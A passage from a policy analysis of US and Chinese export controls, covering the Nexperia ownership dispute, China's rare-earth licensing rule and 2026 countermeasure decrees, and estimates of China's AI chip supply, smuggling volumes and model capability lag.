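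BIS based the Affiliates Rule on ownership rather than control mainly because the Treasury has long used a 50 percent ownership rule for sanctions, and many companies already screen for it. A percentage is also easier to check than influence, at least where ownership records are public. Under the rule, signs of control such as shared board members call for further checks but do not bring a company under the restrictions.

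The test can therefore miss a company that a listed party runs with a 45 percent stake, and cover one whose listed owner has lost all influence. In the second case, BIS can exempt the subsidiary if it poses no significant risk of passing goods to its owner. This gives a company like Nexperia a reason to show that its owner does not control it, even though control is not part of the basic test.

### A Dutch company with a listed owner

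Nexperia makes diodes, transistors and other basic chips, and ships more than 110 billion products a year. It grew out of the semiconductor business of Philips, the Dutch electronics company. Wingtech bought it in stages between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). The Netherlands had no general law for screening investments at the time.

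BIS put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024. The listing did not cover Nexperia, which was a separate company, so its suppliers could carry on as before. The Affiliates Rule extended the restrictions to Nexperia because Wingtech owned all of the company. Suppliers would need licences to send Nexperia anything subject to the EAR, which could include machines, spare parts and design software. The rule did not forbid Nexperia to sell its own chips. BIS gave companies in many allied countries about 60 days before the restrictions applied to them.

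### The Dutch order

On 30 September Vincent Karremans, the Dutch economic affairs minister, invoked the Goods Availability Act, which lets ministers order companies to keep essential goods available in an emergency. No minister had used the act since it came into force in 1952 (Taylor Wessing, 2025). For a year, Nexperia could not change its assets, intellectual property, operations or staff without permission. The minister could also block or reverse decisions that threatened the company's future as a European business.

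The government's order left Nexperia's shares and votes with Wingtech and let ordinary production continue. A court removed Wingtech from control, though press reports often said that the government had seized the company.

On 1 October several Nexperia directors asked the Enterprise Chamber, the company law division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, to investigate the company. On 7 October the court suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, the founder of Wingtech. It also placed all but one of Nexperia's shares under an independent administrator and appointed a director with a deciding vote. According to Silicon Canals, the court found that Zhang had transferred banking powers from finance executives to people without financial expertise, one of whom had not yet started work at Nexperia. IO+'s *Dutch court orders investigation over Nexperia's conduct* (2026) also reports an allegation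 that Zhang placed large orders with another company he owned.

The Dutch government says the court acted independently of the minister's order, and the court said in February 2026 that the order had played no role in its decision. However, the minister told parliament in a letter published by the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, that the state had joined the court case as an interested party to explain the order and the public interests involved.

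Even these measures would probably not have taken Nexperia out of the Affiliates Rule. Just Auto's *Dutch court orders Nexperia probe* reports that Wingtech's subsidiary Yuching Holding still owned the shares, although it could no longer vote most of them. Nexperia would have needed new majority owners or an exemption from BIS.

### China's ban and the car factories

On 4 October, eight days before the Dutch government announced its order, China's commerce ministry barred Nexperia's Chinese business and its subcontractors from exporting certain finished parts. The response was powerful because Nexperia made many of its wafers in Europe but sent them to China for packaging. About 70 percent of its shipments had come from one plant in Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

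Nexperia's chips are cheap, but a carmaker cannot finish a car without them, and approving a substitute takes time. Honda had to stop making some models, and companies including Mercedes-Benz searched for other suppliers.

China eased the ban after Presidents Trump and Xi met on 30 October, agreeing to let supplies resume and beginning to exempt exports for civilian use. The Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act (Wbg), 6th of November 2025* (2025) says that China and the United States had informed the Dutch government of their deal, which suggests that the Dutch had little part in negotiating it. On 19 November Karremans suspended the order and called the suspension a constructive step in response to China's goodwill. The court's measures stayed in place, so Wingtech did not regain control.

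The order was meant to protect Europe's supply of chips, but the Chinese response interrupted that supply within days. Karremans had designed the order so that all exports could continue, but he had no power over the plant in Dongguan. In a parliamentary debate recorded by Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch official gazette, a member of the Volt party accepted that intervention had been necessary but called the method messy. The member also asked whether the order would have been enough without the court. The question is fair, because the court's measures outlasted the order and did more to change who ran Nexperia. But the minister could not have known on 30 September that the directors would go to court the next day, or that they would win.

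### How far the United States influenced the decision

By June 2025, American officials had reportedly told the Dutch government that Nexperia would remain under American controls unless it replaced Zhang and separated itself further from Wingtech, according to Morgan Lewis' *Dutch and German Regulators Scrutinize Nexperia Transactions Amid US Export Pressures* (2025). Documents from the Dutch court case also mention a meeting between the two governments about Nexperia that month. The Government of the Netherlands says in its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) that it had been seeking an exemption for Nexperia from the Affiliates Rule.

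The claim that the United States caused or requested the order is an inference. The one-day gap between the rule and the order suggests a link, but the Dutch could hardly have prepared such an order overnight, and they may have known for months that the rule was coming. Zhang's conduct in September also gave them a reason to act that was unrelated to the United States.

The evidence of an indirect influence is better. In its February 2026 ruling, quoted in The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*, the court found indications that Zhang had changed the company's strategy without consulting colleagues, "under the threat of upcoming sanctions". Nexperia had also stopped keeping to agreements with the economic affairs ministry. Zhang's lawyer told the court that the company had considered a plan, called Project Rainbow, to sell its European factories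 and so reduce the risk of being listed by the United States. IO+ reports that other executives did not know of the plan.

The threat of American restrictions therefore seems to have contributed to the conduct that alarmed the Dutch government, regardless of what American officials asked for. An ownership test is likely to create this kind of pressure. The Netherlands had let Wingtech buy Nexperia, and investment screening could not easily help years after the purchase. Once BIS treated the owner's identity as a danger in itself, the Dutch government could let Nexperia risk losing American supplies, ask for an exemption or try to reduce the owner's control. The United States could create this choice without taking any action against the Dutch government.

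The Netherlands also had to deal with most of the consequences. BIS suspended the rule from 10 November 2025 in return for China's suspension of its rare earth controls. By then Nexperia had split in two, and suspending the rule did not reunite it.

### Four accounts of the dispute

The Dutch government accuses Zhang of improperly transferring assets, money, technology and knowledge to a foreign entity, and says that its order was not directed at China. It also claimed that Wingtech planned to move European production to China, according to The Star's *China grants exemptions to export curbs on Nexperia chips for civilian use* (2025). Project Rainbow, a plan to sell European factories, gives some support to the fear of losing them, but it does not show that Wingtech planned to move them to China.

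China's commerce ministry blames the Dutch government for "improper intervention" in a company's internal affairs. By that account, the Dutch order started the supply crisis, although China's export ban stopped the shipments.

Wingtech says the Dutch action took it by surprise, and its lawyers describe Zhang as a successful businessman guiding Nexperia through geopolitical trouble. In October 2025, Wingtech insisted that any deal to restart exports include his return. Nexperia's Dutch management replies that Wingtech and Yuching are willing to sacrifice Nexperia's interests to other interests.

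Each side blames the other for the split. Nexperia's Chinese business says that the Dutch headquarters cut off its wafer supply, while the headquarters says that the Chinese managers had stopped following instructions. Both claims can be true. The investigation that the court ordered in February 2026 concerns how Nexperia was managed more than who started the trade dispute.

### Two courts and a possible new owner

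In May 2026 Wingtech sued Nexperia and its managers in Dongguan for 8 billion yuan and the return of control. The Chinese court later froze 2.14 billion yuan in assets belonging to Nexperia and a related equipment maker. In the Netherlands, Nexperia has in turn sued Wingtech, Zhang and its own Chinese business for damages it puts at $2 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026).

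On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan. In one, Wingtech demanded an end to the Dutch investigation, and in the other it demanded all the shares in Nexperia's main Dutch company, free of charge, if the investigation went on. Wingtech faces fines of up to €300 million if it disobeys. It plans to appeal and says the ruling has no effect in China.

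The same ruling let the court-appointed officials look for investors. Wingtech says the officials had proposed a "Two Circles" structure, in which Wingtech would keep the Chinese companies and outside investors would take a controlling stake in the rest. It calls this expropriation and discrimination against Chinese investors. In Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026), the officials deny that they are preparing a majority sale or trying to divide the company. They say Wingtech and the Chinese managers have already split it in practice.

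The officials also argue that giving control back to Wingtech would endanger Nexperia because of export controls and other policies in several countries. They do not name the Affiliates Rule, but it is an obvious example. BIS has extended the suspension only to 10 January 2027, and the rule will then return unless BIS acts again. (Red Flag 29 is suspended too, although Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) says that it still applies. The suspension covers the part of the regulations that contains it.)

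If the rule returns, an investor that has bought 40 percent of Nexperia will own part of a restricted company, because Wingtech will have 60 percent. If the investor buys 51 percent instead, Wingtech's stake will fall below the threshold, and the rule will not cover Nexperia as long as no other listed party owns shares. Even while suspended, the rule therefore gives investors a reason to insist on the majority stake that Wingtech refuses to sell.

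## China's rare earth rule of October 2025

On 9 October 2025, ten days after BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) issued Announcement 61, which required a Chinese licence for certain products made outside China that contained Chinese rare earths or were made with Chinese rare earth technology. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals. Manufacturers add some of them, such as dysprosium and terbium, to magnets so the magnets stay strong at high temperatures.

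According to White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls*, China had never before required export licences for trade between two places outside its borders. The clauses on foreign-made goods were due to start on 1 December, but China suspended the rule in November, so they have never applied.

### What the rule covers

MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) has a list in two parts. The first part names 13 rare earth metals, alloys and oxides. The second covers magnets that contain samarium, terbium or dysprosium, parts that contain those magnets, and sputtering targets, the blocks of material from which a deposition machine knocks atoms to coat a chip. A company outside mainland China would need a licence to send any of these to another place outside the mainland:

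- a foreign-made magnet, part or target, if Chinese materials from the first part of the list make up at least 0.1 percent of its value
- any listed item made abroad with Chinese technology for mining, separating, smelting or recycling rare earths, or for making magnets
- any listed item of Chinese origin, wherever it is now

The technology clause has no minimum share. The original text, MOFCOM's *商务部公告 2025 第 61 号* (2025), requires only the technology to be Chinese, though one English translation suggests that the rare earths must be Chinese too. A Malaysian refinery that processes Australian ore by a Chinese method would therefore need Chinese permission to export listed metals to Japan.

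MOFCOM would normally refuse licences for foreign military users, for military purposes, and for companies on its control list or watchlist. It would also normally refuse them for subsidiaries in which a company on either list holds 50 percent or more. Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) describes this 50 percent test as a direct response to the Affiliates Rule.

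Officials would decide case by case on licence applications for items used to develop or make logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, memory chips with at least 256 layers, and the machines and materials for making either. All advanced AI processors fall within that range, so China would gain a say over supplies to the leading chip factories in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. Case-by-case review would also apply to items for AI research with potential military uses. It is unclear how officials would distinguish such research from work that improves "military potential", for which they would normally refuse a licence.

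### The authority and the American model

The rule's legal basis is Article 49 of the Chinese State Council's *Regulation on Export Controls for Dual-Use Items* (2024), in force since December 2024. It lets MOFCOM apply Chinese export rules to foreigners who supply certain items from one place outside China to another. A year before Announcement 61, Covington (2024) noted that the article resembles the American de minimis and FDP rules.

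Article 49 could also support a broader rule with an equipment test like the American one, because it covers foreign goods made with Chinese technologies "or other dual-use items", which could include Chinese machines. But the article refers to transfers to "specific" countries or parties, whereas Announcement 61 covers every destination outside China. A foreign company could therefore argue that Announcement 61 exceeds MOFCOM's powers, though it would have to persuade Chinese officials or a Chinese court.

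| Feature | Announcement 61 | American rules |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum content | Chinese rare earths worth 0.1 percent of the item | More than 25 percent controlled American content for most destinations, but no minimum for some items |
| Production test | Chinese rare earth technology | Listed American technology or software, or equipment based on it |
| Products | Rare earth materials, magnets, parts and targets, and some products made from them | From specified chips and machines to any product at all, depending on the rule |
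| Destinations | Everywhere outside mainland China | Depends on the rule |
| Seller's knowledge | No such condition | A condition of most FDP rules |
| Owners on a list | Normally refusal if one holds 50 percent | Licence requirement if they hold 50 percent together (suspended) |
| Statement to the next buyer | Compulsory | Voluntary |

China's content threshold is 0.1 percent of a product's value, while the usual American threshold is 25 percent. But rare earths rarely make up more than a tiny part of a product's value, so a 25 percent threshold would cover few products besides the materials themselves. The United States applies a stricter threshold than China's to some chipmaking machines, which a single American chip can bring under American control.

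### A $50 million chipmaking machine

Suppose a Dutch company sells a chipmaking machine to a factory in Taiwan for $50 million. The threshold is:

50,000,000 × 0.001 = $50,000

The announcement's list does not include whole machines, but they can still need a licence under the terms of a model declaration that anyone supplying a controlled material or part must give the next buyer. The declaration states that a product made from the supplied item also needs a licence if the product can be used independently and Chinese controlled rare earths exceed 0.1 percent of its value. The machine would therefore need a Chinese licence if it contained $60,000 worth of the listed materials, but not if it contained $40,000.

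Few machines would probably reach that figure through their magnets. If dysprosium costs $500 per kilogram and makes up 5 percent of a magnet's weight, the machine would need:

50,000 ÷ 500 = 100 kilograms of dysprosium

100 ÷ 0.05 = 2,000 kilograms of magnets

(The neodymium in the same magnets does not count, because it is not on the list.)

Spare parts would reach the threshold much more easily. A $20,000 replacement motor would reach it with only $20 of listed material, or 40 grams of dysprosium at the same price. The rule could therefore disrupt machine servicing more than sales of new machines.

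In either case, the supplier would have to trace each magnet through the motor maker, the magnet maker and the alloy producer back to the refinery. It would need to know which listed elements the magnet contained, how much of them came from China and what they were worth. It would also have to ask whether any company in that chain had used Chinese technology, and who owned the customer. A laboratory can find dysprosium in a magnet but cannot easily tell which country refined it, so the supplier would depend on its own suppliers' declarations. MOFCOM says these declarations do not excuse anyone from making further checks.

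### Escalation and the Busan truce

In December 2024, after the Biden administration tightened its controls on chips and chipmaking machines, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on most countries, China began requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths, under MOFCOM's *Announcement No.18 of 2025* (2025).

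Announcement 61 was one of six that China issued on 9 October. The others covered rare earth equipment and technology, more of the rare earth metals, battery materials, and superhard materials such as industrial diamonds. According to Project Blue's *China's Ministry of Commerce announces enhanced export controls on rare earths*, only four rare earths remained uncontrolled.

The ministry said it acted because foreigners had been passing Chinese rare earths to military users (CLS Fintech, *Ministry of Commerce*, 2025). The timing and the 50 percent test suggest that the Affiliates Rule also influenced the decision. But Chinese officials had held the necessary power for ten months, and they are unlikely to have prepared all six announcements in the ten days after that rule.

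Trump and Xi reached a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. MOFCOM's *商务部、海关总署公告 2025 年第 70 号* (2025) suspended all six announcements from 7 November 2025 to 10 November 2026, and the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule. The day before the Chinese suspension was due to end, China extended it to 10 January 2027, according to Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The American suspension and the wider trade truce end on the same day.

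The suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony has a different end date because the ban comes from the December 2024 notice. China suspended that part of the notice on 9 November 2025 and has extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026).

| Chinese measure | Position in early December 2026 |
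|---|---|
| Licences for seven rare earths, April 2025 | In force |
| Announcement 61 and the five others of October 2025 | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States | Suspended to 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use exports to American military users | In force |

In VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund says that general licensing requirements for the minerals remain. An American chipmaker can buy Chinese gallium again, but its supplier still needs a license.

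### The decrees of 2026

China also gave itself more ways to punish companies for obeying other governments. It had issued blocking rules in 2021 but did not use them until 2 May 2026, when MOFCOM forbade compliance with American sanctions on five Chinese companies over Iranian oil. By then the State Council, China's cabinet, had issued two broader decrees.

Article 15 of Decree 834, which PwC (2026) dates to 31 March, allows officials to investigate a foreign company that harms Chinese supply chains by cutting off trade with Chinese companies. They can then restrict its investment and trade in China and bar its staff from entering the country. Mondaq's *Two Regulations, One Direction* warns that ending a contract to comply with foreign sanctions could be enough to start an investigation.

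The same decree makes it riskier to collect information about supply chains inside China. Officials can act against audits that break existing data or security laws, though the decree does not forbid ordinary audits. If Announcement 61 returns, a foreign manufacturer will have to trace its Chinese rare earths and be careful about how it collects that information.

Decree 835, of 7 April, is about foreign claims of jurisdiction. The text in Xinhua's *Regulations on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) directs officials to consider whether a foreign government has an appropriate connection to the conduct it regulates. If they find a foreign measure improper, they can say so publicly. Nobody may carry out or help carry out an improper measure, although Chinese citizens and organisations can apply for permission.

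China claims jurisdiction abroad on the same basis as the American FDP rules, an "appropriate nexus", which makes it harder for China to object to those rules in principle. If Chinese technology is enough for China to regulate a magnet made in Japan, American technology should be enough for the United States to regulate a chip made in Taiwan.

Lawyers differ on how severe Decree 835 is. Jones Day's *Caught In The Crossfire* says violators could face asset freezes and a place on a new "Malicious Entity List". CTILS's *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (2026), a commentary by two Chinese lawyers, expects the list to be mainly for politicians, think tanks and advisers. In their view, a company risks official penalties only if it disobeys an order addressed to it, though Chinese companies could sue it for damages before that. This milder reading fits the decree's separate steps,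 but it is uncertain because the government has published no detailed rules.

### A supplier with two sets of orders

If the MATCH Act, the American bill on chipmaking machines, became law, a Dutch company that had agreed to deliver a machine to a Chinese chipmaker would face conflicting orders from the United States to stop and from China to deliver.

Decree 835 leaves disputes about trade between China and third countries to the 2021 blocking rules where those apply. MOFCOM could therefore forbid the company from complying with the American order, and the customer could sue for its losses in a Chinese court. CTILS's *China Upgrades Countermeasure Toolbox* (2026) explains that Chinese companies can apply for an exemption and should receive an answer within 30 days. A subsidiary registered in China could probably apply, but its Dutch parent could not. The EU's blocking statute would not help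 either, because it does not cover American export controls.

| What the supplier does | Risk from the United States | Risk from China |
|---|---|---|
| Delivers the machine | Fines and loss of American parts | None under these rules |
| Stops because of the American order | None | A lawsuit, and penalties under the blocking rules or Decree 834 |
| Stops because the Dutch government refuses a licence | None | Weaker case under the blocking rules, but Decree 834 could still apply |

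A Dutch refusal is probably the company's best option, because it would then be obeying its own government's export law, which is a much more ordinary use of jurisdiction. China could still retaliate, but its dispute would be mainly with the Netherlands.

Unless the Dutch government refused, a company like ASML would probably obey the United States, because it makes most of its sales outside China and depends on American light sources. China also has a reason to hold back, because its chipmakers need the company's engineers to keep their existing machines running. The company's choice would be harder if China could also stop its supply of magnets.

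### Copying and leverage

China largely copied the American method. Announcement 61 has close equivalents of the de minimis rule, the FDP rule and the Affiliates Rule, and China gives a similar justification, the risk of military use. The main difference is that the Chinese rule starts from a group of materials, while the American rules cover a much wider range of technology.

The claim that China's leverage is of a different kind has less support. China controls 91 percent of rare earth refining and 94 percent of magnet production, according to Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026), which gives no source. Factories use up magnets and sputtering targets, so a ban can stop production as soon as stocks run out. A chip factory that loses access to new American machines can keep using its old ones, but it needs spare parts and servicing, which the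 United States can withhold just as quickly.

China's position may be easier to replace, given enough money and time, because other countries already mine and refine rare earths. News items published alongside CLS Fintech's report describe a $565 million American financing offer to Serra Verde, a Brazilian producer that aims for 6,500 tonnes a year by 2027. That is about a tenth of the 62,585 tonnes China exported in 2025, and the Brazilian output would still need refining. Trump's prediction in November 2026 that the United States would catch up within ten months therefore looks very optimistic. The technology clause could further slow the search for substitutes, because it would let China restrict sales by new foreign refineries that use Chinese methods.

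The United States has a much longer enforcement record, including the penalties against Seagate and Bosch. China has no enforcement record for the foreign-made goods covered by Announcement 61, and its customs officers cannot inspect a shipment from Germany to Texas. China's most practical penalty is cutting off a company's Chinese supplies. In April 2026, during the truce, MOFCOM put seven European organisations on its control list, including the arms makers FN Herstal and Hensoldt. It barred both Chinese exporters and foreigners from supplying them with Chinese dual-use goods. There is no public evidence of how many foreign suppliers obeyed.

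China's strongest leverage so far has come from ordinary border controls. Its rare earth exports fell sharply in April and May 2025 after it introduced the licence requirement, and recovered from June as it reached agreements with the United States and Europe, according to SunSirs (2026). China caused that shortage without authority over foreign companies. It would need such authority mainly to stop a Japanese or German company from passing Chinese material on to a buyer that China wanted to cut off, such as an American weapons maker.

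## Measured effects on AI hardware and research

Huawei is on course to make nearly twice as many AI processors in 2026 as in 2025, though its share of world output is small. Neither fact establishes whether American controls have worked, because their effect is the difference between what China has and what it would have had without them, and nobody can observe the latter.

Comparing China before and after October 2022 is a limited way to measure the controls' effects, because so much else changed. The Chinese government was already subsidising chipmaking heavily. Chinese companies stocked up on chips, memory and machines before new rules took effect, so a rule could appear to have little effect for a year or two and then a severe one. Licence policy also kept changing. Nvidia could sell the H20, a weaker processor it had designed for China, until the United States banned the sales in April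 2025. The United States lifted the ban in July, and China then restricted imports of the chip.

The better evidence comes from following particular inputs, such as memory, back to the rule that cut them off.

### How much computing power China has

Analysts usually convert chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up four sources of computing power in this way.

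| Source | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.35 million |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The figures for legal purchases and Chinese chips are based largely on company sales. The figures for smuggling and renting come from simulations that draw each uncertain quantity at random 200,000 times and record the spread of results. The total for renting depends heavily on guesses about a few large projects in Southeast Asia.

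A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on the computing that Chinese models need for training and daily use, was also about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but the ranges are so wide that it could be luck.

If the estimate is roughly right, rented chips were China's largest single source of computing power, at 36 percent of the total. The November 2026 rule on foreign data centres therefore affects more computing power than ending all smuggling would.

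The figure for Chinese-designed chips overstates what Chinese factories can do, because it includes Huawei processors with TSMC dies and South Korean memory. It also depends on Huawei's specifications being accurate. ChinaTalk counts an Ascend 910C as about 77 percent of an H100, but DeepSeek's researchers put it at 60 percent, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. At that rate, the 650,000 Ascend 910Cs would equal 390,000 H100s instead of 499,000.

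### Huawei's output depends on memory

The research group Epoch AI has the most detailed estimate of Huawei's production. Epoch AI's 2026 report on Huawei puts it at 800,000 processors in 2025 and 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 4.5 million and 5.9 million for Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so the gap in computing power is wider. For 2026 it is 880,000 H100-equivalents against 23 million:

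100 × 880,000 ÷ 23,000,000 = 3.8 percent

At the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence ranges, Huawei's share reaches only 6 percent.

Epoch AI calculated the 2026 figure from how many processors each source of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) could equip, because HBM is what Huawei lacks most.

| Huawei processor | Likely source of memory | Number in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower Chinese memory instead of HBM | 750,000 |
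| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Half of the processors have HBM, and foreign suppliers made the memory for about two-thirds of those:

100 × (430,000 + 80,000) ÷ 750,000 = 68 percent

Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to run out in 2026. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at about 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even using the highest estimate for Huawei and the lowest for Nvidia, Nvidia would make more than 20 times as much.

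That forecast already assumes very fast growth. In it, China's main memory maker, ChangXin, increases the wafers it uses for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028, and Huawei gets at least 65 percent of the output. The smuggling figures are the weakest part, because Epoch AI inferred them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and calls them highly speculative.

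### The gap between the chips

Huawei's Ascend 950DT is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. In 4-bit calculations, Nvidia's current B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the Ascend 950 series, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead to reach about 17.5 times in 2027.

Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its next system links 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in a current Nvidia rack. But distant chips in a system that large have to share connections, so its speed depends on how well the software keeps related work close together. Huawei's software is far behind Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia.

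The loss of TSMC probably also changed the design of Huawei's chips. The 910C has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres, many of them from TSMC. The 950 series, which depends much more on SMIC, has two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank them because a large die is more likely to contain a defect. Suppose 70 percent of SMIC's phone dies work, at 137 square millimetres each. With the same density of defects, the share of working dies would be:

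- 665 square millimetres: 0.70^(665 ÷ 137) = 18 percent
- 400 square millimetres: 0.70^(400 ÷ 137) = 35 percent

The smaller die nearly doubles the share of dies that work but leaves less room for circuits. The 70 percent figure is an assumption because SMIC does not publish its yields.

### Separating the FDP rules from other controls

Several kinds of control contributed to these shortages, and the FDP rules were essential for only some of them.

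| What Chinese companies have trouble getting | Control mainly responsible | Does it depend on an FDP rule? |
|---|---|---|
| HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix | American rules of December 2024 | Yes |
| Huawei's own designs, made by TSMC | American rules of 2020 | Yes |
| Nvidia's best processors | American chip rules since 2022 | For shipments straight from Taiwan |
| EUV lithography machines | Dutch licensing | No |
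| Advanced American etching and deposition machines | American rules since 2022 | No, if they ship from the United States |

The effect of the FDP rule is clearest in memory. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in the last months of 2024, before the American controls took effect, so Samsung and SK Hynix were evidently willing to sell. Without the rule, they could probably have supplied far more than China's own memory makers can, and Huawei would not have had to design a processor around slower memory.

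The causes of Huawei's less advanced circuits are harder to separate. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips. Huawei cannot use TSMC because of the FDP rules, and SMIC cannot match TSMC largely because it cannot buy EUV machines. If either control had been missing, Huawei might have avoided much of this gap, so it makes little sense to attribute a percentage of it to each.

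The controls on machines seem to have limited the quality of Chinese production more than the quantity. In 2025 the chip research firm SemiAnalysis gave what it called a conservative estimate of SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below: 45,000 wafers a month by the end of that year and 80,000 in 2027. It estimated that Huawei's AI chips needed at most 20,000 a month. But SMIC takes about eight months to turn a wafer into a finished Huawei Ascend chip, compared with about three at TSMC for similar processes, according to JP Morgan estimates reported by Tom's Hardware. Other Chinese designers also want the wafers. Cambricon, for example, is aiming for 500,000 AI chips in 2026 and faces the same limits on wafers and memory.

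Chinese demand has also moved towards machines that no country's export controls cover. Besi, a Dutch company, makes tools that bond one die on top of another, a technique Huawei plans to use in its AI chips from 2030. China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. That share also depends on other customers' orders, so it is only a rough signal of Chinese demand.

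### Smuggled chips

Three groups have estimated how many AI chips smugglers brought into China. The first estimate, by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), extrapolated from known cases. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) has the highest central estimate.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total through 2025, with 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 140,000 chips | None | None |
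| ChinaTalk | 140,000, taken from CNAS | 312,000 H100-equivalents | 452,000 (193,500 to 1.35 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 H100-equivalents | 480,000 H100-equivalents | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |

Epoch AI estimated the number of AI chips smuggled into China in two ways. On the export side, it collected indictments and press investigations covering almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, discounted that total because many of the allegations are unproven, and then allowed for undetected cases. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the likely number of sellers by the likely sales of each.

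Everything on the export side depends on the share of smuggling that investigators detect, which Epoch AI puts at anywhere from 10 to 80 percent. Suppose the known cases brought 150,000 H100-equivalents into China:

- if investigators detect 80 percent: 150,000 ÷ 0.80 = 187,500
- if they detect 25 percent: 150,000 ÷ 0.25 = 600,000
- if they detect 10 percent: 150,000 ÷ 0.10 = 1.5 million

That is close to the full range that Epoch AI gets from this method, 180,000 to 1.6 million.

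The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed much of the CNAS method for the Chinese side. Customs data provide a separate check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain the difference, though trade statistics often disagree for reasons unrelated to smuggling.

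Smuggling weakens the controls, but judging by the prices of smuggled chips, the controls still seem to have an effect. One broker sold chips that had cost about $180 million for $230 million, a 28 percent markup, and another sold about $50 million worth for $103 million, a 106 percent markup. Buyers would not pay that much extra for chips they could easily get legally. Part of the markup compensates smugglers for the risk of being caught, and that cost also results from the controls.

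### Lost sales and new suppliers

Nvidia sold almost $18 billion worth of H20s to China before the ban of April 2025. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since said that the company's share of the Chinese market has "dropped to zero". Huawei, meanwhile, expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026.

Huawei's revenue does not measure the sales Nvidia lost because of American rules. China's own restrictions kept out H20s that the United States was willing to allow. Huawei would also have sold some chips anyway, because Chinese buyers had reason to want a supplier that Washington could not cut off. Nvidia's loss also depends on what else it could do with the same factory capacity, since in a shortage it can sell many of the chips to other buyers.

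To isolate the effect on American suppliers, a researcher would have to compare companies whose Chinese customers came under controls with similar companies whose customers did not. Comparing one company's sales before and after a rule is not enough, especially during an AI boom.

The controls' effect on innovation is hard to measure for the same reason. Huawei's plan to stack logic dies is probably a response to the controls, because SMIC cannot shrink its circuits much further. Huawei says its 2026 phone chip, the first it has partly stacked, fits 54 percent more transistors into the same area. But Nvidia is expected to stack dies on a much more advanced process in 2028, two years before Huawei does so in an AI chip. The controls may have made Huawei adopt stacking earlier, but no one can observe what it would have done without them.

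Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, measure something narrower, the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips. They find that the recent change in American policy reduces it from 23.6 times to 3.54 times:

23.6 ÷ 3.54 = 6.7

That is about how much faster the H200 is than the H20, so the improvement seems to come from counting the H200 as available. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the January rule could permit the export of up to one million chips. But very few of the approved chips had reached China by July 2026, so a calculation based on the rules overstates what Chinese companies gained.

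### How far Chinese models trail

By most measures, the best Chinese models are four to nine months behind the best American ones. On Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, they have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) found it about eight months behind, after fitting a statistical model to 16 benchmarks and 35 models. On the resulting scale, 200 points mean three times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260:

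3^((1,260 − 800) ÷ 200) = 12.5

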